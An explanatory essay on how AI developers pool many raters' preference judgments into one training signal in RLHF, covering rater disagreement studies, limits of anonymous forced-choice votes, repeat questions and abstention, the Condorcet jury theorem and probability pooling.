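# Pooling Human Judgments for AI Training Without the Reasons Behind Them

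## How many people's judgments become one training signal

Companies train AI chatbots partly by paying people to compare or score a model's answers. They combine these judgments into a single number for each answer, then adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI established the standard approach in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers usually record what people chose but rarely ask why.

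A person who judges a model's output is a rater (papers also say annotator, labeller or voter). The rater's verdict may be a score, a choice between two answers, a ranking or a probability. Any procedure that turns many verdicts into one is an aggregation rule, and scholars have studied such rules since at least the eighteenth century, in a field now called social choice theory. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that RLHF belongs in that field. When raters genuinely disagree, a developer who fits one score to all their verdicts is also deciding how to trade off their views. An and Du (2026) argue more broadly in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a machine learning system's loss function, the formula whose value training reduces, works as an aggregation rule, though nobody may have examined it as one.

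### From a question to a trained model

The process starts with a prompt, the text a user might type. For example, a person who takes tablets for high blood pressure might ask whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The model's answers are partly random, so the developer can get several different ones from the same prompt. Answer A is that a low dose for a few days is usually fine, and it includes the dose. Answer B is to wait and ask a pharmacist, with an explanation of why.

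Ten raters now compare the two. Six choose A and four choose B.

The form raters fill in affects what they can report. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, compares several designs. One is a five-point scale whose midpoint means "about the same". Another, which Anthropic used for its early Claude models, is an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. Before training, almost everyone reduces these ratings to pairwise comparisons, which record only the chosen response and the rejected one. A judgment that response A is slightly better is then recorded the same way as a judgment that response B is dangerous. If raters must choose one response and the data don't identify them, the result is an anonymous forced choice.

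Next the developer has to reconcile the six raters who chose A with the four who did not. One way is to take the majority verdict and record that A is better, as if all ten had chosen it. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this and discard the size of the split as noise. The alternative is to feed every comparison into a reward model, a second AI model that learns to predict raters' choices and gives any response a numerical score. The usual statistical method for this, the Bradley-Terry model, dates from 1952. Fitting the reward model reconciles the judgments without an explicit vote. The reward model also has to generalize far beyond its data, to responses no rater saw, prompts outside the collection and users nobody asked.

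In the last step, the developer trains the policy, which is the chatbot itself, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. In the idealised solution, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e* raised to the power (strength × score), where a weaker penalty means a higher strength. If response A scores 0.4 higher than response B, training multiplies the odds of A over B by about 1.5 at a strength of 1, and by about 55 at a strength of 10. This is why Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

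### How much developers still rely on human verdicts

Human comparisons were central to this process in 2022, but by 2026 there were alternatives. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from two other sources of reward. One is the checkable answer, mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare the model's output with a known solution. The other is the rubric, a written list of criteria. An AI judge scores the response on each criterion, and the developer combines the scores into one number.

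*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how published training recipes have changed. Around 2022, developers followed a single sequence from human demonstrations to a reward model to reinforcement learning. In 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks became the main stage. In 2026, many developers train a set of specialist models and merge their skills into one. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert guessed that some human preference data is probably still used, that AI-generated data plays a much bigger role, and that reward models are no longer the key target of training.

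NVIDIA's open models still use pooled human judgments, but as the source of one skill among many. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a general model that learns from a range of specialist teachers. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), one of the teachers is an "alignment teacher" for chat quality and fit with human preferences. NVIDIA trains it primarily by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data.

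The big closed developers disclose less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data among the training material, as does Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026, updated in July) for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection", while it describes the later training as aiming for behaviour that fits a written constitution. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data from vendors and experienced professionals but does not single out preference verdicts. Neither Google's summary nor OpenAI's gives the share that such verdicts make up.

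Many AI judges and rubrics are themselves based on human verdicts, so they don't fully replace them. NVIDIA trained the AI judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on its own preference dataset, HelpSteer3, a subset of visitors' votes on the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and some synthetic safety data. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a method for models that generate images, starts from pairs that people have already judged. An AI model writes five candidate rubrics for each pair, and a verifier checks that the rubric supports the person's choice. The rubric reads like a reason for that choice, but the model wrote it to fit the verdict, and the person may have chosen on different grounds.

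Pooled verdicts are therefore used for fewer things than in 2022, mainly tone, helpfulness, judgment and other matters that no program can check. These are also the matters on which people are most likely to differ for reasons that nobody can simply mark right or wrong.

### Verdicts and the reasons behind them

A reason is what a verdict rests on. In the ibuprofen case the verdict "B is better" could rest on any of these:

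- **Evidence.** The rater knows that ibuprofen can weaken some blood-pressure drugs and strain the kidneys.
- **A reading of the task.** The rater takes the question as a request for an explanation, where a colleague takes it as a request for a yes or no.
- **A standard or value.** The rater believes that a chatbot should never clear someone to take a drug.
- **A taste.** The rater likes the gentler tone.

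One person's judgment can rest on more than one kind of ground, and how often each kind occurs is an empirical question. The kinds still need different handling. If the ground is evidence, one informed rater may deserve more weight than nine uninformed ones, but more medical knowledge would not settle a disagreement about taste.

A plain error, such as clicking the wrong button or skimming past the dose in answer A, has no reason behind it that the rater would defend on a second look. A false belief about ibuprofen still counts as a reason, because the rater relied on it and correct information could change the verdict. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, lists other ways a choice can differ from what the chooser prefers, including habit, fatigue, context and strategy. In its example, doctors' prescribing shifts over the day as they tire, so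 a system that learned equally from all their decisions would treat some effects of fatigue as preferences.

### What it means to discard information

An aggregation rule discards information about reasons when it gives the same output for two groups whose reasons differ. For example, two panels of ten raters might compare answers A and B. On the first panel, six choose A because it is short, and four choose B because they know about the drug interaction. On the second, six choose A because they recognise its dose as correct, and four choose B because they like its tone. Any rule that takes in only the verdicts must treat the panels alike because both split six to four, even though the minority has the relevant medical knowledge on the first panel and the majority has it on the second.

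Let *r* stand for the reasons of everyone on a panel, *v*(*r*) for the verdicts those reasons lead to, and *F* for the rule that combines the verdicts. The developer sees only *F*(*v*(*r*)). If *v*(*r*) = *v*(*r*′) for two different sets of reasons, no choice of *F* can distinguish them, because the difference was already lost when the developer collected the verdicts. To recover any of it, the developer needs further data, such as who gave each verdict and how the same people judged other prompts. The rule can lose more information, as when majority voting gives the same output for six to four as for ten to none.

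Combining many people's judgments into one training signal discards some information on purpose, as any summary does. The loss does harm only if the discarded information would have changed what the developer should train the model to do.

### Three stories behind one split

Suppose the developer's file on the ibuprofen question records ten choices, six for A and four for B, without names. Very different groups of people could have made those choices.

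Perhaps every rater finds A slightly better on the whole, but that impression shifts with attention, mood and whatever they just read, so each has about a 60 percent chance of choosing A on any given day. If the same ten people answered again tomorrow, the split might be seven to three, and some of today's A voters would switch.

Alternatively, all the raters may hold firm views. Six may choose A because they believe an adult who asks a direct question should get a direct answer, while four choose B because they believe a chatbot must send such questions to a pharmacist. This disagreement is persistent, meaning the same raters would split the same way if they judged again.

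Or perhaps none of the ten people sees a difference that matters. The form has no button for a tie, so each picks an answer anyway, maybe the one on the left. If their choices amount to tosses of a fair coin, they will split six to four, in one direction or the other, about 41% of the time.

### Four ways to pool, and the appeal of verdicts alone

A developer could combine these people's judgments in several ways. With averaged ratings, each rater scores each answer and the developer takes the mean. In a prediction market, people bet on an outcome that someone will later check, and the trading price serves as the group's probability. A voting rule takes choices or rankings and returns a winner or a collective order; as *Aggregation* points out, different rules can return different winners from the same ballots. A learned reward model generalises from many comparisons to score answers that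 no rater has seen. In their standard forms, all four methods use people's verdicts without the reasons behind them.

Developers have good reasons not to ask people to explain their judgments. The first is cost, though even unexplained judgments are expensive. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, and buyers throw out much of the first batches. Written critiques take more effort per judgment. Lambert describes them as a richer signal that is harder to collect, and says developers do not often use them extensively.

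Collecting only verdicts also makes it easy to keep raters independent. If eleven people each have a 60 percent chance of picking the better answer, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority picks it about 75 percent of the time. If they read one another's arguments first, a confident rater can persuade several others to make the same mistake, and the eleven verdicts then carry less information than eleven independent ones would.

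The most basic reason to collect judgments without explanations is that people can often recognise a good answer without being able to say what makes it good. Halpern and colleagues attribute the turn to human feedback to this gap. Nobody can write down in advance everything a chatbot should and should not do, because the judgments depend on tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs, but people can compare two concrete answers well enough. A rater who has to explain the choice may leave out what is hard to put into words, or make up an explanation that had little to do with the choice.

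## Why raters disagree, and what their votes reveal about it

For years, outside researchers had little evidence about why raters disagree, because public preference datasets either had one rater per comparison or came with the verdicts already merged. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual verdicts behind two existing datasets, with support from the datasets' creators, and studied cases where the raters had split.

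### What raters disagree about

The first dataset, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, four raters chose the better answer or called a tie, and marked whether the better one was significantly or slightly better. The second, HelpSteer2, has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred a preference from the difference between the two scores. Most of the prompts came from real users' conversations with chatbots.

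Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Overall agreement between raters was modest, at 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The original HelpSteer2 release made raters appear to agree more because its makers had dropped the pairs with high disagreement.

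To find the causes, the researchers drew up a list from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 fresh pairs from each. They arrived at ten causes in four classes:

| Class | What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Which of several readings of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
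| Response style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One kind of refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
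| Errors | Mistakes or made-up content in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because many pairs had more than one cause. With samples this small, a reported 20% could be off by around ten percentage points.

The coders, who study disagreement professionally and could see both answers, agreed only moderately about why the raters had split. Agreement between two coders on the exact set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is again the level expected by chance. On a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets, agreement was 0.68 and 0.62.

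The classes fit the four kinds of reason fairly well. An ambiguous prompt leads to different readings of the task. When one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer described such a server and the other printed a command prompt. Disagreements about style are mostly matters of taste, though a rater who wants a less technical answer may simply know less about the subject. Disagreements about refusals involve standards, as with a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Disagreements about errors involve evidence, since one rater may notice a false claim that another misses.

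Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual leanings and not from their mistakes. They estimate that factors like length, complexity or how raters read the prompt influence over 75% of disagreements. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) restate this in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, saying that fewer than a quarter of the cases are pure annotation error.

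That restatement is a little too strong. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the models' answers, which some raters missed or took less seriously than others. The table has no category for raters who clicked the wrong button or chose without thinking. The explanations also come from the researchers rather than the raters, and two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so someone else can usually find a difference that might explain a split. The study does show that most disagreements have a plausible explanation other than rater error, but it is harder to establish whether that explanation is why the raters disagreed.

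The study is also getting old. It first appeared in October 2024, and Zhang and colleagues presented it at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in July 2025. Both datasets contain answers from models that are now several generations behind, so the mix of causes behind disagreements has probably shifted, particularly for errors and refusals, though raters' preferences about length are less likely to have changed.

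### Verdicts with no opinion behind them

Later work has raised a more basic doubt about whether a verdict always expresses a preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no stable view and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A related line of psychology holds that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For instance, they respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate.

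In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked whether individual raters score similar items consistently, using two datasets with scores out of 100. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, the researchers found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical items. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of them (20%). In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, the scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 cases (36%), under a looser definition of similar.

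Some reversals are hard to explain except as noise. One PRISM rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to standard chatbot greetings on three occasions, each in reply to "Hello". A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in more technical language.

The researchers examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt and response were identical but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four looked like careless rating, and one like a real view that had not yet settled. The 57% is a share of these conflicts, not of all ratings. It also depends on the researchers' criterion for a non-attitude, which was that the content gave no plausible basis for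 a preference, so a conflict over a greeting would qualify almost automatically.

Inconsistent raters in PluriHarms did not err equally in both directions, so their errors would not largely cancel even in a big sample. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in scores could come from the scale, since a rater who marks nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would give a better reward model.

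These rates don't carry over directly to pairwise comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier than scoring an abstract quality, and that many such choices probably rest on stable preferences. But their findings and those of Zhang and colleagues could both be true of the same dataset. When raters split over a long answer and a short one, some may consistently prefer short answers, while others may just have happened to notice the length that day.

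### What anonymous votes leave open

A developer may not be able to distinguish those two situations using the votes alone. In the workshop paper *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out exactly how much anonymous forced choices leave undetermined.

The model treats one comparison at a time and assigns each underlying response a value: +1 for preferring A, −1 for preferring B, and 0 for no strict preference. A 0 covers ties, refusals to judge and judgments that the two answers can't be compared. In the model, each rater *z* has a stable disposition described by two numbers. The first, *a*(*z*), is the chance that the rater has no strict preference when asked. The second, *m*(*z*), is the chance of preferring A minus the chance of preferring B. Someone who always prefers A has *m* = 1, and someone who prefers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time has *m*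 = 0.2.

Three quantities then summarise the whole population:

- **μ**, the average of *m*(*z*), is the overall direction of preference.
- **τ**, the variance of *m*(*z*) from one rater to another, is persistent disagreement.
- **α**, the average of *a*(*z*), is the share of responses with no strict preference.

On a form without a tie button, the model assumes that people with no strict preference toss a fair coin. The share of votes for A is then (1 + μ)/2. If 60% of a large population choose A, as in the six-to-four split on the ibuprofen question, μ is 0.2. (Ten votes alone would leave μ itself uncertain, so take the 60% as exact.)

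The votes put only loose limits on α and τ. A rater who has no strict preference in a fraction *a* of cases can lean one way in at most the remaining 1 − *a*, so |*m*| is at most 1 − *a*. Averaging over raters shows that α is at most 1 − |μ|. Since |*m*| is also at most 1, *m*² is at most |*m*|, and so the average of *m*² is at most 1 − α. The variance τ is the average of *m*² minus μ², so it is at most 1 − α − μ².

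Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits is possible and produces the same votes. With μ = 0.2, α can be anything from 0 to 0.8. If α is 0, τ can be anything from 0 to 0.96. Here are four populations that a developer with anonymous forced choices could never tell apart:

| Population | Votes for A | τ | α | Same rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Would abstain if allowed |
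|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, with a 60% chance of preferring A | 60% | 0 | 0 | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always prefer A, 40% always prefer B | 60% | 0.96 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always prefer A, 80% never have a preference | 60% | 0.16 | 0.8 | 40% | 80% |
| Everyone has no preference 80% of the time and prefers A the rest | 60% | 0 | 0.8 | 48% | 80% |

Collecting a million more votes would give a very precise estimate of μ but leave τ and α as uncertain as before. If two populations produce the same votes, any test to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, which is no better than guessing. This limit affects a lot of existing research, since Halpern and colleagues note that most of the methods they survey take as input only the share of people who prefer one response to another.

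### Asking twice and allowing abstention

The last two columns of the table point to a remedy. A developer can first identify persistent disagreement by asking some raters the same question again.

1. Take votes from two different raters. One chooses A and the other B with probability (1 − μ²)/2. For μ = 0.2 this is 48%, whichever population the raters come from.
2. Take two votes from the same rater. A rater with disposition *m* chooses A with probability (1 + *m*)/2 each time, and so gives two different answers with probability (1 − *m*²)/2. Averaged over all raters, that comes to (1 − μ² − τ)/2.
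3. Subtract the second rate from the first. What remains is τ/2.

In the population with firm views, different raters disagree 48% of the time and nobody changes their answer, so the gap between disagreement with others and disagreement with oneself is 0.48, and τ is 0.96. In the population where everyone wavers, raters disagree with themselves as often as with each other, so the gap and τ are both 0.

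Repeat questions can't separate the first population from the fourth, since the figures are 60% and 48% in both. To separate them, the form needs a "no preference" button. The share of raters who press it is α, and the share choosing A minus the share choosing B is still μ. The button alone can't separate the first population from the second, because nobody in either would press it. A developer who wants all three numbers needs both repeat questions and the button.

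Both remedies make assumptions about how raters behave. The repeat method treats a rater's two answers as independent draws. If raters remember last week's answer and stick to it, their preferences will look firmer than they are, and the estimate of τ will be too high. If people without a preference tend to pick one answer instead of choosing as if by coin toss, the votes no longer give a reliable value even for μ. A rater in a hurry may also press "no preference" to avoid reading two long answers.

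Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, generated from the constructions in their proofs. They simulated three kinds of population with matching votes: one with little persistent disagreement and few abstentions, one with a lot of persistent disagreement, and one with many abstentions. A rule that used only forced choices did about as well as guessing, while one that also used repeats and abstentions could reliably identify all three. This confirms that the formulas work when the assumptions hold, but it doesn't show how well real raters fit those assumptions. The paper does not estimate τ for any real dataset.

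Another obstacle is the number of votes required. If τ and α each lie at least 0.1 away from the cut-offs, the paper's guarantee of classifying one comparison correctly with 95% confidence requires roughly 15,000 repeat pairs and 61,000 ordinary votes on that comparison. The guarantee is conservative, but MultiPref has only four votes per comparison. Estimating the average τ over a whole dataset would take far fewer votes per comparison, because a developer can average the gap between the two disagreement rates over thousands of comparisons, with a single repeat on each. Even that is seldom possible with existing data because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the more widely used datasets.

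### How strongly people feel and how widely they differ

The quantity τ describes how predictably people choose, not how much they care. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by 1 unit of benefit and 30% prefer B by 4 units. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group chooses A about 73% of the time and the second about 2% of the time, so A gets nearly 52% of the votes. Yet raters are better off with B by half a unit on average. The curve that converts strength of preference into probability of choice flattens at the ends, so a very strong preference affects the vote count only slightly more than a fairly strong one.

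In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that nobody can learn the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons when raters are of different types. They also show that no M-estimator can consistently recover the spread of benefits across raters without information about them. An M-estimator is any method that picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data, as most machine learning does in practice, and a consistent method converges on the truth as data accumulate.

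Their remedy requires knowing only that two verdicts came from the same person, not who that person is. A model trained on many such pairs learns to predict how one person's choices go together. The researchers then use it to estimate *J*₁, the chance that someone would pick A both times if asked twice, and *J*₂, the chance that the person would pick A and then B. The sum *J*₁ + *J*₂ is the overall chance of picking A. Subtracting its square from *J*₁ gives the variance between raters in how likely they are to pick A. This variance is τ/4 in the notation of Saravanan and colleagues, and for the 60/40 population with firm views it is 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24. Finally, the researchers convert this variance into units of benefit. The paired verdicts can be about different prompts, so nobody has to answer the same question twice, but the result then depends on how well the model generalises.

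In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many linked verdicts a developer needs to rank AI models by their average benefit to users. The obvious method estimates each user's strength of preference, caps it at the largest possible value and averages the results. The cap introduces a bias, because the method can underestimate someone with the strongest possible preference but can't overestimate them. To overcome this bias, the number of repeats per user and task has to grow with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap in average benefit between two models, so halving the gap quadruples the number of repeats. Better estimators need only about log(1/Δ) repeats, which increases by a fixed amount when the gap halves. No method can do better than that in the worst case.

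One of their methods draws the number of repeats at random, and the average number stays constant whatever the size of the gap. Current practice still falls short. In the January 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each, on whatever questions they chose to ask.

Other researchers learn more from each rater by assuming more about how preferences work. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes every response by a list of numerical features and every rater by a list of weights on those features. With one comparison per rater, its method can find the response with the highest average benefit. This is compatible with Shirali and colleagues' result because Ge and colleagues assume that all raters' weights have the same overall size, so nobody cares more in total than anyone else, and that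 the developer can ask about any combination of features. A rater who feels strongly about one feature must then feel less strongly about others, and answers to a wide enough range of questions reveal this.

Even under these assumptions, one comparison per rater can't show how unequally people benefit. Two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the entire distribution of weights. A single graded comparison, in which raters also indicate whether their preference is strong, is also enough, but developers usually discard these grades before training.

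Changing the question can also help. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, imagine a population in which half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have the opposite weights. The raters' votes split 50/50 on every pairwise comparison, as they would if every rater were indifferent or if the two halves disagreed about some other feature.

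When raters choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, almost nobody picks the medium one if half strongly prefer long answers and half strongly prefer short ones. If nobody cares about length, a third pick it. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one best-of-three choice per rater is enough to recover the full mix of preferences, provided that benefit is a weighted sum of features and the choices offered vary enough. One pairwise choice per rater would not achieve this, however many raters there were.

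Response times might provide similar information with little extra effort. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which evidence for A or B builds up in the mind, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. By giving quick choices more weight, the method can recover the population's average strength of preference from one anonymous choice per person. Without response times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

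The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on an experiment in which people chose between rewards available at different times. It worked well on both, while a method that used only the choices stayed biased. AI answers are a harder case, since a rater may take longer over a pair just because the answers are long. The method also assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing. The researchers suggest adjustments for both problems. Standard preference datasets don't yet include response times.

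### Conflict within one person

So far we have assumed that each rater has a single disposition, perhaps an unstable one, but a rater can also have two that conflict. On the ibuprofen question, the same rater may see merit in both a direct answer and a referral to a pharmacist.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having several priorities, each with its own ranking of how an automated system should behave. It distinguishes two states that a forced choice hides. In conflict, strong priorities favor opposite options, as in a choice between saving one's mother and saving a thousand strangers. In indifference, the choice affects none of the person's priorities, as in a choice between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag. In either state, a person may answer arbitrarily and change the answer next time.

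This complicates the reading of τ. If every rater is torn in the same way, each may pick A on some days and B on others, and τ will be 0. A developer who concluded that the disagreement was only noise would miss a conflict of values that all the raters share. An abstention button would help, but α counts torn and indifferent raters together, so a separate button for each would be better. In their simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their priorities, even with one button for both states. When the simulated people resolved conflicts in ways the learning method did not expect, such as at random or always by the same priority, the loss of accuracy was large on some measures and modest on others.

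Raters can't express some priorities in a single comparison. A rater might want a chatbot to treat questions from the political left and right alike. Whether an answer to a left-wing user does this depends on what the chatbot tells right-wing users, which the comparison doesn't show. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable. They prove that a learner cannot detect the most strongly inseparable ones from answers to separate comparisons, even if it suspects they exist. Their examples come mostly from simpler systems, such as rules for allocating scarce resources, but the argument applies wherever people judge one case at a time.

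### Persistent disagreement without a reason

Suppose a developer repeats questions, lets raters abstain and recruits enough of them, and finds that μ is 0.2, τ is 0.96 and α is 0. The raters have firm views and split 60/40, but the relevant medical knowledge could lie with either the majority or the minority, as in the two panels described earlier, and all three numbers would be the same. Repeating the question doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a rater who knows about a drug interaction and a rater who likes a gentle tone will both give the same answer again.

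Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that the stable differences τ measures may come from values, but may also come from different scoring standards or understandings of the task. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can apply their own meaning consistently and pass every repeat test. A developer who concluded that these raters have different values might build three versions of a chatbot when clearer instructions would have been enough. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend detecting this problem by interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or by testing statistically whether the same item works differently for different groups.

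A rater's votes on many prompts offer some clues to their reasons. If the raters who chose the cautious answer about ibuprofen also choose cautious answers about tax and bicycle repair, they probably have a general standard. If they are more cautious than other raters only on questions about medicines, they may know something the others don't. Chidambaram and colleagues' method sorts raters into groups by their patterns of choice and trains a separate model for each group. But the groups are unlabeled, and a preference for caution on medical questions could still reflect pharmacy training, a bad experience with a drug or a belief that chatbots should stay out of medicine.

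Outsiders can make even this kind of inference only if developers release verdicts that can be traced to individual raters, under pseudonyms if necessary. Xu and colleagues call for developers to do this and to share more information about who the raters are. They cite an analysis that found the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds or training after 2022.

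## Averaged ratings

The simplest way to combine judgments is to average them. If raters give scores or probabilities, the developer takes the mean. If they choose between labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", the developer keeps the majority label.

These averages don't show how much the raters disagreed. Four scores of 3 out of 5 have the same mean as scores of 1, 5, 1 and 5, though the first four raters may have found the answer mediocre while the second four loved or hated it. Storing the variance with the mean (0 for the first set, 4 for the second) would preserve this difference, but it would not show whether the raters who gave a 1 had found a mistake or disliked the tone.

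How much this matters depends on what the scores measure. If a score measures how much the rater benefits from the answer, and a point is worth the same to everyone, the mean is the average benefit and the two answers are equally good on that measure. If the scores are estimates of a single fact, such as how accurate the answer is, then scores of 1, 5, 1, 5 mean that at least two people are badly wrong. Averaging estimates a fact well when people's errors are unrelated, because the errors then tend to cancel.

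### When majorities are right

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance, above one half, of picking the correct option, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The chance of a correct majority then rises with the number of voters (counting odd numbers only, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

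A panel of 101 raters who are each right 60% of the time has a correct majority about 98% of the time, compared with 75% for the panel of eleven described earlier. On average, 61 of the 101 vote correctly, and the number typically varies by only about five between questions, so it rarely drops below the 51 needed for a majority.

Raters can violate the independence assumption without talking to each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes cast in secret can be correlated because they have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or a hot and noisy room. Raters who work for the same developer usually follow the same guidelines and read the same answers, so a fluent answer that contains a false claim can fool most of them.

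Suppose three-quarters of the questions are straightforward, and each rater judges those correctly 70% of the time. The other quarter come with a fluent but false answer, and each rater gets those right only 30% of the time. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority does much worse than Condorcet's theorem would predict:

| Number of raters | Correct majority if errors are unrelated | Correct majority if errors are shared | Correct majority on the misleading questions alone |
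|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% | 8% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% | almost 0% |

A million raters would not improve on 75%. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) proved the general result that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority converges to the chance that the shared evidence is not misleading. They think this applies to every courtroom and many expert panels.

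On the misleading questions alone, the raters' errors are independent again, but each rater is wrong more often than right, so the theorem's competence assumption fails instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. It suggests assuming only that voters face favorable circumstances at least as often as equally unfavorable ones. The example in the table meets that condition, and its larger panels perform better but are never infallible.

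The raters' reasons could reveal a shared error that their votes alone would not show. If 70 of 101 raters approve an answer because it cites a study, and the study does not exist, all 70 approvals rest on the same piece of bad evidence.

The theorem also applies only when one of the options is correct. When raters choose between two answers by taste, a bigger panel gives a better estimate of which taste is more common, but that doesn't make the more common taste correct.

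Even when Condorcet's assumptions hold, the majority label discards useful information about the size of the majority. If ten independent raters are each right 60% of the time, and both options were equally likely to be correct beforehand, each vote for an option multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote against it divides them by 1.5. A six-to-four majority and a unanimous panel therefore produce the same label, although the first is right with odds of 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, and the second is right 98% of the time.

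### Pooling probabilities

Raters who report probabilities express their uncertainty directly, but an average can still misrepresent what they know together. Suppose four people estimate the chance that an answer about a medicine is accurate. All four started at 0.5, and after looking into it, each says 0.7.

A probability of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, so each person's evidence multiplied the odds by about 2.33. If the four people found different pieces of evidence that are independent given the truth, someone who knew all four pieces would multiply even odds by 2.33 four times and get about 30 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. If all four people read the same article, they have only one piece of evidence, and the pooled probability should be 0.7. The plain average is 0.7 in both cases.

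Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use a small example to show that forecasts alone cannot settle whether the forecasters saw the same evidence. A basket holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one at random, and two people each see one flip of it come up heads. Each should now assign probability 2/3 to the two-headed coin. The right pooled probability is also 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but 4/5 if they watched different flips.

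The same basket shows why averages of good forecasts tend to be too cautious. Suppose the two people always watch different flips. When both see heads, the average of their forecasts is 2/3, but the coin has two heads in 80% of such cases. When one sees heads and the other sees tails, the average is 1/3 (from 2/3 and 0), but the coin is certainly fair. Each person is calibrated, meaning that events they give a probability of 2/3 happen two-thirds of the time, but their average is not. It is too close to 1/2 in both cases, which is an instance of a general result that Satopää and colleagues cite.

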